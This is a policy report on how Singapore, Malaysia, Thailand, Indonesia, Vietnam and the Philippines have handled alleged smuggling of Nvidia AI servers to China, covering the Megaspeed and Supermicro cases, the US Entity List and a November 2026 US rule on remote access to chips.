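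The June check was a voluntary post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared. The US departments said that BIS agents carried it out with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport to stop her from leaving.

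This was the most effective cooperation in the case, but the agents may have checked in the wrong country, since the servers had gone on to Malaysia. If they visited only Megaspeed's premises in Singapore, they could have read its records and questioned its chief executive but not counted the servers.

#### The request for help with Supermicro

Singapore's police also wanted information about Supermicro, whose files should show what buyers had told the company. Supermicro has an office in Singapore, so police may have been able to demand some documents locally, but they evidently could not get everything. On 7 July 2025, police and the Attorney-General's Chambers asked US authorities to help get the company to cooperate. From September, they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

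On 12 November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had received "limited information or assistance in respect of" Supermicro. Some news reports wrongly applied this complaint to the whole Megaspeed inquiry. The ministry also said Singapore had sought information from the countries the servers went to, but it did not say what those countries had provided.

The Straits Times asked three US agencies about the complaint. The State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not respond, and the Justice Department pointed to a March 2026 press release, Garekar reported. The department had announced in that release the arrest of Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others for allegedly sending about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. US prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

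The arrests may explain the lack of help. Prosecutors preparing a case against people at Supermicro might not want to share evidence about the company with a foreign police force, or alert its staff by pressing the company to cooperate. But US officials have not given this reason publicly, and it would explain the lack of help in the months before the arrests better than in the eight months after them. Shanmugam also told parliament that US authorities had not approached Singapore about what appears to be the same case.

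The joint statement of 16 November did not answer Singapore's complaint either. The US departments described the June 2025 check and said they had charged seventeen defendants in six separate chip-smuggling investigations, but did not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests.

#### The decision to let Alice Huang leave

Singapore's police consulted the Attorney-General's Chambers and concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over Megaspeed's declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She left the same day.

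In hindsight, the decision is open to criticism because Singapore let an important witness go while it was still investigating her company and had a possible charge against her for what she had told police. The six other people under investigation have not been in Singapore since February 2025. But police had already kept her passport for eight months, and the ministry said they had handled similar cases the same way. Neither government has mentioned a US request to arrest or extradite her, although the Justice Department had taken over the US criminal investigation after the June 2025 check.

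Singapore and the United States have since played down the disagreement. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, discussed the case with US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. They agreed to keep communicating but announced no next steps. On 16 November, Teo said that this communication would include matters involving Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working with the United States on chip export enforcement while continuing to investigate Megaspeed for possible breaches of Singapore law, according to Wong Pei Ting's *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

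### Malaysia's statements of November 2026

On 10 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country had not started investigating Speedmatrix. He told the news site Malaysiakini that nobody had given the ministry evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. Malaysia would assess any credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority under its own laws, Chuah reported.

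On 12 November, Johari added that he could not see what law the government would use to investigate if Speedmatrix had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres. He was right about chips that had stayed in Malaysia, but he assumed that they had stayed, which an investigation would need to establish.

According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026), MITI changed its emphasis on 13 November, saying it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips that Speedmatrix brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether that was lawful. It also said that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It said its visits to data centres that Speedmatrix used were part of "regular monitoring of the data centre sector" and that companies should not present them as a finding of innocence.

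MITI confirmed part of Megaspeed's December 2025 statement, because its officials had been inside these data centres. It did not say when they went, how many servers they saw or whether they compared the servers with any import records. Without that comparison, the visits could not show that all the imported servers were there.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was more reassuring than his trade ministry. Asked the same day about Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, he said, "There has not been any indication of that." He also said Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States but would cooperate, according to Teoh.

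His statement is hard to reconcile with Singapore's. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked the Malaysian authorities for information about servers in its investigation. The two statements could both be true if Singapore's police asked Malaysia's informally, or if the request did not name Megaspeed. A formal request for evidence usually goes through legal channels and takes longer to prepare. If both statements are true, Singapore spent 20 months without making the kind of request that Malaysia's leaders said they were waiting for.

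The customs checks were still under way on 19 November, when the deputy trade minister discussed them in parliament. Malaysia has not announced any findings.

### The US Entity List

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The same rule added six other companies: Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Megaspeed (Thailand), PT Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore). Anyone supplying these seven companies with any item covered by US export regulations now needs a licence, which BIS will presumptively deny.

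BIS listed the seven because of a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not find that any of them had diverted chips. Singapore would need to prove a false statement to convict Megaspeed, while BIS needed only a judgement about risk to cut the company off from American technology. The listing is therefore weak evidence that smuggling took place, though it shows that the inspections Megaspeed had cited did not satisfy BIS.

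The six other companies are not all parts of Megaspeed; Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Liang (2026) reported in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied any diversion and said it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend its rights. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian subsidiary, under Malaysia. MITI corrected this the next day.

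The listing probably came too late to stop Megaspeed from building its stock of chips, since Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list 17 months earlier. The listing extends the ban to other suppliers and to spare parts, but the chips already in Malaysia will still run.

It also covers only the companies that BIS named. In 2025, BIS wrote a rule to extend controls to affiliates of listed companies, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, an unlisted subsidiary would not automatically face the same restrictions, although suppliers would have good reason to be suspicious of it.

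### Malaysia's notice to data centres

Malaysia responded to the listings on 24 November, when MITI said the investment agency MIDA would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) presented this as an order in its headline. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) described it as advice, which is closer to MITI's wording as Tan reported it. In Tan's account, MITI cited no statute or penalty for operators that kept Speedmatrix as a tenant. It promised action against anyone who had "contravened any laws" but did not identify a law against renting space to a company on a US list. The notice therefore seems to have no legal force of its own.

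Operators will probably follow MIDA's advice anyway. They need American chips and could end up on the Entity List themselves. An operator that gave Speedmatrix a replacement Nvidia server could now violate US law, although leasing floor space is not in itself an export. MIDA also deals with companies seeking to invest in Malaysia, so an operator planning another data centre would not want to ignore its advice.

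The lack of legal force matters more if a tenant objects. Suppose Speedmatrix has three years left on a lease and has paid its rent. If a binding government order required the eviction, the operator could argue that Malaysian law had left it no choice. If the government had only advised it, the operator would need grounds in the lease, such as a clause allowing termination if the tenant came under foreign sanctions. Without such a clause, the operator might have to choose between a lawsuit from Speedmatrix and conflict with the US government.

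Malaysia may have a stronger power, because the minister could designate Speedmatrix as a prohibited end user under the Strategic Trade Act. This would make it illegal under Malaysian law to supply Speedmatrix with servers. It might not stop an operator from providing space and electricity, since the power applies to items. MITI did not announce a designation on 24 November.

Advice also fits better than an order with Malaysia's position that it recognises only UN sanctions. If the government ordered operators to exclude every company on a US list, it would be enforcing unilateral American sanctions. By advising them, it can leave the decision to the operators and still show Washington that it has acted. It had reason to act quickly because BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), due for publication five days before the notice, threatened consequences for countries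 that tolerate evasion of the new US chip rule.

The notice could also make Speedmatrix's servers harder to track. If every operator in Malaysia refused to host the company, it would have to store the servers, sell them or try to send them abroad. Exporting them openly would require a Malaysian permit, but servers are easier to lose in transit than in a known building. Malaysia could have counted the servers and recorded their serial numbers before telling operators to turn the company away. Neither MITI nor MIDA has announced doing so.

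### The cost to YTL Power

The case cost a Malaysian company billions of ringgit before BIS listed anyone. YTL Power, the parent of YTL's data-centre business, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, between 10 and 13 November, according to Teoh. The loss was 275 times the RM20 million maximum fine for a company that intentionally breaks Malaysia's catch-all export control.

Investors were trying to estimate how much of YTL's business depended on Megaspeed. One analyst told Teoh that if the share was significant, there would be problems enforcing contracts and finding new customers. The market was also expecting tighter US controls on chips and on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which may explain part of the fall. The loss is on paper, and YTL could recover much of it if Megaspeed turned out to be a small customer.

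Other companies also had trouble raising money. Banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said, "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you". Mustaffa reported that investors and lenders were still reassessing the risks in Johor after BIS published its new rule and listed Speedmatrix.

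This gives the Malaysian government conflicting incentives. A public investigation could frighten lenders away from data centres that have done nothing wrong. But YTL's shares fell even without one, in the same week that Johari said there was nothing to investigate. An earlier audit of Speedmatrix's servers might have let the government give investors a count of them.

### Unwillingness, legal limits and missing information

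The best evidence that Malaysia was unwilling to act is how quickly it changed its mind. Its law did not change between 10 and 13 November, and Anwar said it still had no formal foreign request. If MITI could ask customs to trace Speedmatrix's chips on 13 November, it could have done so in December 2025, when Megaspeed publicly answered the Bloomberg report. Singapore began investigating its own server case after an anonymous tip, without waiting for a foreign request or firm evidence.

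Still, Malaysia had taken steps against smuggling. Its investigators had looked for the servers in Singapore's fraud case in 2025, and it had introduced the export permit. But it seems to have been reluctant to investigate a company that was bringing in expensive equipment and renting space from local landlords, until doing nothing became more politically damaging.

Singapore is harder to accuse of being unwilling to act. It began investigating Megaspeed before it knew that the US government was interested, and it kept the company's chief executive in the country for eight months. It could have been tougher on her for misleading the police, but a conviction for that would not have shown where the servers went.

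Legal limits mattered most for the Alibaba allegation. If Speedmatrix imported its chips honestly, kept them in Johor and rented them to Alibaba, Malaysia had no obvious offence to prosecute, even if it wanted to act. Singapore's prosecutors would still have needed a false statement to bring a case, and Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would not identify Alibaba as the user. By 24 November, Malaysia had the names of the companies that Washington wanted it to exclude, but it still only advised its data centres.

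Both governments also lacked information, which was probably the main obstacle to investigating the re-export allegation. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Supermicro should know which machines they sold and to whom. Singapore has the declarations that buyers made there. Malaysia has customs records and can send officials into the data centres. Each government needs information that the other parties hold. As late as 1 December, Malaysia was asking the United States for a list of the companies importing AI chips.

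If the United States gave Malaysia the serial numbers of the servers that Megaspeed and its suppliers had sent to Speedmatrix, inspectors could compare them with the machines in the racks. A missing server might be in storage, under repair or in China, but Speedmatrix would have to explain each one. To test the Alibaba allegation, inspectors would need to see the company's customer contracts and usage records instead.

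## Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines

The US reportedly suspects a Bangkok company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to China (Hawkins and Lindberg, *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, Bloomberg, May 2026). A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment. The export licences that Thailand introduced in July 2026 do not cover AI chips, and the announced aims of its data-centre policy committee do not mention the data centres' customers. A Chinese startup gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, apparently without breaking any law. Vietnam and the Philippines have export-control laws that also cover goods in transit, but it is unknown whether either government has used them to stop shipments of AI chips.

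### Thailand's licences for dual-use goods

Thailand's 2019 export-control law came into force on 1 January 2020, according to Baker McKenzie's *Thailand*. It covers goods related to weapons of mass destruction, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Section 12 lets the commerce ministry require licences, have exporters certify their own goods, or take other measures such as checking end uses and end users, according to *Thailand's Strategic Trade Control Regulatory Updates* by Rongratana (2024), a Thai trade officer.

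The ministry started with those checks, a catch-all control that took effect on 26 December 2021, according to VATupdate (2021). They are compulsory where there is reasonable doubt about whether an item's use or user is connected to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

In July 2024, more than four years after the law came into force, Thailand had still not enforced its licensing measure for dual-use items, according to The Star's *Thailand to introduce licensing measures for dual use items* (2024). By then or soon afterwards, the government had identified 1,775 such items in ten categories (0 to 9), using the European Union's classifications, according to Mondaq.

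Thailand made export licences compulsory for Category 0, which covers nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, on 30 July 2026, according to KPMG's *Thailand* (2026). Exporters register with the Department of Foreign Trade, apply online and attach product specifications and an end-use statement, according to PwC's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026). The requirement applies only to goods whose control codes begin with 0A, 0B or 0C, according to Thomson Reuters' *Thailand imposes export and re-export permit requirements on selected nuclear-related dual-use goods*.

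AI chips do not have those codes. In the European system, electronics are in Category 3 and computers in Category 4, and the July requirement does not apply to either. If a Thai-owned company in Bangkok sold 100 AI servers to a cloud company in Hangzhou in August 2026, it would need a US licence but not a Thai one. The catch-all would apply only if there was reasonable doubt about a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and an ordinary cloud company would seldom raise such doubt. If the seller described the servers accurately to Thai customs, it might not break any Thai law.

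Malaysia's catch-all has the same weakness, but its directive at least names AI chips and instructs exporters to produce a US re-export licence. Thailand has no known equivalent of that directive.

The gap may close, since DHL reports that the Thai ministry is phasing in the licences and PwC expected it to add more items soon. If the ministry adds electronics and computers, Thailand's law could be better than Malaysia's, because exporters of listed goods would need a licence whether or not they suspected the buyer. But the European list does not simply copy the American thresholds for AI chips, so some chips might need a US licence but not a Thai one.

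DHL says that the measure covers re-exports as well as exports. This matters for AI servers because companies import them into Thailand, so sending them out again would be a re-export. It is unknown whether a later phase will also cover containers that only change ships at Laem Chabang, Thailand's main port. None of these measures covers foreign customers who rent computing time on servers that stay in Thailand.

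Suphajee, the commerce minister, said the licences would assure foreign partners that Thailand "is not a source of uncontrolled dual-use items", according to The Nation's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports*. Thailand now has a working licence system for nuclear equipment, but that would not do much to reassure a US official worried about AI servers.

### The Supermicro prosecution

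In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to send servers to China without US licences. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the buyer as "Company-1", a company based in Southeast Asia.

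According to the prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China and told Company-1's executives what to order. Company-1 placed the orders as if the servers were for its own use, and the conspirators gave Supermicro false documents to support this. Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

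Company-1 bought about US$2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least US$510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Diffusion Rule would have required a US licence for shipments to Thailand from 15 May, so the conspirators may have been trying to ship the servers before then.

Supermicro had noticed Company-1's rapid growth. Hawkins and Lindberg, citing the indictment, reported that sales to the company reached nearly US$100 million in the quarter ending June 2024, and that Supermicro audited it and paused shipments to it that October. Supermicro paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, shortly before the busiest weeks of the alleged smuggling.

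For another audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working copies of the servers that had already gone to China. Company-1 also paid for off-site entertainment for one of the auditors. Several days later, BIS asked Supermicro to stop all shipments to Company-1.

The conspirators allegedly used some of the same dummies when a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers. To prepare for the visit, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes, which surveillance cameras recorded. Sun staged the dummies in December 2025 and lied to the officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

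Dummy servers like these could deceive any host government that relies on visits. An inspector who counted boxes and read the stickers could have concluded that every server was there. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the dummies. Malaysia's proposal to compare chips with electricity use might not have helped, because real servers in storage do not use electricity either. But a company that keeps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing computers in storage should have to explain why.

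Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and the case against them remains unproven. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

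### Whether Company-1 is Thai

The indictment does not name a Thai company. People familiar with the matter told Hawkins and Lindberg that Company-1 was Bangkok-based OBON Corp and that Alibaba was one of several customers that received the servers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing. Alibaba denied any involvement and any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro, but did not directly answer whether it had ever used banned Nvidia chips in China.

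Trade records partly support the identification. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Supermicro paused its shipments to Company-1. They rose again in April and May 2025 and slowed a few months later. Few companies in the region could have bought servers on that scale and in that pattern. The records cover only OBON's imports, so they cannot show whether it sent anything to China.

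OBON is connected to Thailand's national AI programme. In May 2024 it announced that it would launch Siam AI, a cloud company that became Nvidia's first official cloud partner in Thailand. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, a nephew of the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, ran OBON until at least that month. He said that he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI, that he could not comment on the suspicions about OBON, and that Siam AI was not involved. Bloomberg's reporters could not reach OBON for comment. Its listed telephone number was disconnected, and building staff turned a reporter away.

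### What Thai authorities could have done

It is unknown whether Thai police or customs have opened an investigation, or whether Thai officials took part in the December 2025 inspection, as Singaporean officials did when BIS visited Megaspeed. All known action came from the United States or Supermicro. BIS stopped the shipments, US prosecutors brought the charges, and Supermicro carried out the audits that raised concerns.

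US prosecutors needed little help from the host country. Payments for the servers passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw lived in California, and the false documents went to an American company. If the only people involved had been Thais dealing with a supplier in Taiwan, US officials would have had a much weaker case and far fewer people to arrest.

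Thai authorities could investigate without waiting for AI chips to be added to a licence list. If the unmarked boxes left from Thailand, someone had to declare their contents to Thai customs, and a false declaration could be an offence regardless of how the Chinese buyer intended to use the servers. Bloomberg used a commercial database to compare OBON's imports with the dates in the indictment. Thai customs could make the same comparison with its own records and include the export declarations.

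A fraud case like Singapore's, which treats the supplier as the victim, would be harder to make because Supermicro's co-founder allegedly directed the false orders. If the allegations are true, he knew the documents were false, though they may have deceived the company's compliance staff.

Singapore started investigating after only an anonymous tip. Thailand has had more evidence than that, including a US indictment that describes the scheme and a major news report that names a company in Bangkok. The lack of a licence requirement would not justify a failure by Thai authorities to look into it. If they have investigated, they would do well to announce it, because their silence makes them look less willing to act than they are.

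### Orders in the names of Thai companies

A second US case suggests that smugglers can use Thailand without shipping anything there. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began plotting in May 2023 to get servers to China through Thailand. The charges, announced in March 2026, are unproven.

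In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about US$170 million from a California hardware company, claiming to act for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a US licence for export to China. He signed a certificate saying the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than US$20 million of the price.

The order failed when the suppliers started asking about the customer. English asked the hardware company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread about a compliance review. The company replied that Zheng's firm was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. In February 2024, the chips' manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that deal also failed.

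Prosecutors have not named the two Thai companies or said whether they knew what English was doing. He may have used their names without permission. If he did, the companies could be victims of the scheme, and Thai police could have a reason to investigate on their behalf.

Thai customs had nothing to inspect because no servers arrived. But a Thai government office could have made this fraud hard to attempt if it had been able to confirm for the manufacturer, within a few days, whether a Thai company had a data centre, a power connection and any plan to buy 750 servers. Such checks would not have stopped Company-1, which had a warehouse and executives who allegedly vouched for the orders.

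Hawkins and Lindberg reported that by May 2026 the United States had planned or considered chip export controls on Thailand three times without imposing them. BIS included Thailand in the November 2026 rule.

### Thailand's data-centre policy committee

Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants incentives to investors, stopped approving new data centres in April 2026. The government then set up a Data Centre Business Policy Committee under Ekniti Nitithanprapas, the deputy prime minister and finance minister, who scheduled its first meeting for 4 September, according to The Nation's *Thailand tackles data centre loopholes amid divided views* (2026).

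Ekniti wanted the committee to connect the authorities involved, tighten inspections and law enforcement, and weigh the industry's economic, social and environmental effects when setting policy and incentives. The governor of Bangkok and officials from the energy and environment ministries were due to attend the first meeting. The announced aims do not include finding out who rents the servers, what they run on them or where the chips came from. It is unknown whether the committee has since taken up any of these questions.

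The public debate has also been about resources. Supporters say data centres will attract investment and create demand for clean energy. Critics object to the electricity and water they use, and ask whether other industries deserve the incentives more. Neither side has much reason to ask who the customers are, because a data centre in Bangkok would use much the same electricity and water whether it served a Chinese developer training a model or a Thai bank.

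The committee has to fix gaps in the oversight of data centres before anyone can police their customers. No single Thai law covers data centres, and separate authorities handle construction, electricity, factories, investment and telecommunications. Twenty-six operators held telecommunications licences for data-centre services in late July 2026. Ekniti said that relatively few operating data centres had approval from the Board of Investment, and that many operators had relied on gaps in the rules. Some had applied for permission to build warehouses. The government is unlikely to know which chips are in a data centre that it has recorded as a warehouse.

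But the halt on approvals gives the committee some power. Operators want incentives, so the Board of Investment could restart approvals on condition that they report how many AI chips they install and who their largest customers are. It probably would not need a new law to do this. These conditions would not cover operators that never sought approval, which may be the ones most worth checking. The telecommunications regulator could perhaps reach some of them through their licences, although its powers concern communications and data transmission rather than computing.

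The Thailand Development Research Institute, a policy research body, sorted the risks to 750 billion baht of Thai data-centre projects into three groups, partly by how close the projects are to Chinese companies (Bangkokbiznews, 2026). The institute was concerned about the projects' access to American chips. Nvidia had by then told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to suspend deliveries of its AI servers to Thailand (Thailand Business News, *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). The threat to chip supply gives the finance minister an economic reason to ask about customers, even if he has no wish to enforce US rules.

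### A Chinese startup's chips in Jakarta

In Indonesia's best-known case, INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025. An Indonesian company operated the chips in 32 server racks. The case involved no smuggling. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a company that builds AI servers, and lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

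The Journal identified the operator as Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Indonesia's second-largest mobile telecoms company. Indosat was Nvidia's first cloud partner in the country, according to Fortune (2026). Each rack of this type holds 72 chips, so 32 racks hold 2,304. If they all ran continuously for 90 days, they would provide about 5 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the servers in Malaysia's hard-drive case.

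The lawyers' view makes sense if one follows the chips from seller to user. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a company in the United States. Some reports say that Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government has blacklisted for working with the Chinese military, owns part of Aivres. Such a stake did not by itself bar Aivres from buying the chips.

Indonesia was not on BIS's 2023 list of destinations, so in practice the sale to Indosat needed a US licence only if Indosat's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Indosat was formed in a 2022 merger between a subsidiary of Ooredoo, a Qatari group, and the Asian telecoms business of Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate. US chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The lawyers presumably regarded Ooredoo as the ultimate parent, in which case no licence was needed.

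INF Tech rented computing power rather than buying chips, and the chips stayed in Jakarta, so nobody re-exported them. Hawkins and Lindberg described renting chips abroad as generally lawful under US law in May 2026. BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies depended on knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use. INF Tech's work on finance and health did not obviously suggest such a use, though evidence of a military customer could have supported a different case.

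Indosat also had no evident reason to hide anything, which is the main difference from the hard-drive case in Malaysia. There, the data centre asked its Chinese customer to set up a Malaysian company, which might have given a fraud investigator a lead. Complete and honest documents for the Indosat deal would have shown a Chinese company using chips it could not have bought for its Shanghai office.

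### Indonesian law

Indonesia had no comprehensive export-control statute for dual-use goods in 2025. It relied on separate laws on customs, trade, nuclear energy and chemicals. The 2014 Trade Law lets the government restrict exports for reasons that include national security, so the trade ministry could probably control AI chips by regulation. It is unknown whether it has done so, or whether it checks servers in transit through Indonesian ports.

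A law on exports would not have affected INF Tech, but Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which was written for a different purpose, might have. It requires private operators of electronic systems, including cloud providers, to register with the communications ministry and give officials access to systems and data for supervision or law enforcement. The ministry might be able to use it to ask a cloud company about its largest customers. But the regulation mainly concerns online services and content, and an operator could object that renting computing power to INF Tech was legal and gave officials nothing to investigate.

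The Indonesian government's response to the INF Tech report is unknown. The only other known Indonesian link to a diversion inquiry is Megaspeed's blacklisted subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. It is unknown whether that company did anything in Indonesia that officials there could investigate.

### Vietnam's 2025 decree

BIS required licences for AI chips going to Vietnam long before it did so for Thailand or Indonesia, because Vietnam was in country group D:1, which the November 2023 rule covered. In 2024, a shipment of 1,000 AI chips to a Vietnamese company in Hanoi would therefore have needed a BIS licence, while the same shipment to a Thai-owned company in Bangkok would not have.

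Vietnam adopted its own strategic trade controls in Decree 259/2025/ND-CP, which took effect on 10 October 2025. The decree covers exports, goods imported temporarily for re-export, and goods in transit. Vietnam was negotiating tariffs at the time with the United States, which had complained about Chinese goods passing through Vietnam on their way to American buyers, and the decree helped Vietnam show that it could police its borders.

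The power over transit could matter a great deal for AI servers, because Vietnam has a long land border with China. A smuggler could unload servers at Haiphong and truck them to the Chinese region of Guangxi without using a second port. The shipment would need permission if the servers were on Vietnam's control list. Otherwise, officials would probably need grounds to suspect a connection with weapons, as in Thailand and Malaysia.

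It is unknown whether Vietnam's list of controlled goods includes AI chips. The decree regulates the movement of goods, so it does not appear to cover foreign companies that rent chips in Vietnam. It is also unknown whether Vietnam has punished anyone under the decree. It is little more than a year old, so a lack of cases would not yet mean much.

### The Philippines' Strategic Trade Management Act

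The Philippines' Strategic Trade Management Act of 2015 (Republic Act No. 10697) is the broadest of the four countries' laws as written. An office in the trade department administers it. The Act covers exports, imports, transit and transshipment of strategic goods, including in economic zones and free ports. It also covers related services, such as arranging a sale between two other countries, financing it or transporting the goods.

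The most unusual part of the Philippine Act is its power over imports, which could produce the import records that Malaysia lacks. If an AI server is a strategic good under the Act, the government can require an authorisation when the server arrives, and then has a record to compare with any later export. It is unknown whether the office uses this power for computer equipment.

The Act applies mainly to goods on a national list, which follows the European list, as Thailand's does. A chip that needs a US licence is not automatically on it. Some AI servers may fall under the entries for high-performance computers or encryption, and an exporter would have to check each model. The Act can also cover unlisted goods, but mainly where there is a link to weapons, so it would again be unlikely to apply to an ordinary Chinese technology company.

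The Philippine Act's definition of export includes sending listed software or technology abroad electronically. This comes closer to covering remote use than anything in Thailand's licences. If a developer in Beijing trained a model in a data centre near Manila and downloaded it, the Act could in principle control that transfer. In practice, a commercial language model is unlikely to match anything on the control list, and the related services the Act covers do not include renting computing time.

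It is unknown whether the Philippines has prosecuted anyone over AI chips. The Act may soon be tested more. According to RYT9 (2026), the Philippines is not among the four Southeast Asian countries BIS named in its November 2026 rule. Resellers who can no longer get chips easily in Johor or Bangkok may try Manila.

### The four states compared

The table lists each government's powers and record. "Unknown" means that no public information settles the point, so it is not the same as "none".

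| State | Legal power over exports | Power over remote use | Known cases | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Licences for nuclear goods since July 2026; catch-all for suspected links to weapons of mass destruction. No known licence requirement for AI chips; transit unknown | No specific power known | US$2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, allegedly bought by a company that Bloomberg's sources identify as OBON; failed orders in the names of two Thai companies | Thai investigation unknown; government declined to comment on OBON |
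| Indonesia | No comprehensive statute in 2025; general power to restrict exports. Use for AI chips and transit unknown | Possible access to cloud providers' data under a 2020 regulation; use for AI training unknown | INF Tech's use of about 2,300 chips in Jakarta, apparently lawful | Unknown |
| Vietnam | 2025 decree covers exports and transit of listed goods; whether AI chips are listed is unknown | None apparent | Unknown | Unknown |
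| Philippines | 2015 Act covers exports, imports, transit and transshipment of listed goods; some AI servers may qualify | Electronic transfer of listed software and technology; none apparent over renting chips | Unknown | Unknown |

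## The November 2026 US licence rule and how host governments answered it

Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply AI chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American. Both requirements are in an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could then change the rule.

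The rule controls who uses chips that never leave a data centre, which no host government in the region had done before. BIS also used the rule to warn other governments that they could face trade penalties if they tolerate evasion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule but did not write it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A host government that asks BIS what a clause means may therefore be asking officials who did not draft it.

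### Supplying a data centre with Chinese customers

The first requirement applies when a company exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies covered by the headquarters test. In Southeast Asia, those companies are mostly Chinese. Computing power is significant if its aggregate TPP exceeds 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster.

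BIS will review these applications case by case. That is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies when a Chinese-owned company outside China wants to buy the chips itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its existing control on in-country transfers to data centres that start serving Chinese companies after their chips have arrived. BIS controls the supply of the chips and any later change in their use, but it did not declare the rental of computing power to be an export. The Malaysian-owned company that installed 2,000 chips in Johor and rented half of them to a developer in Beijing some months later would now need a US licence before the developer logged in, if the chips were Nvidia H100s. It would need the licence even though the chips had not moved, and even if it had bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.

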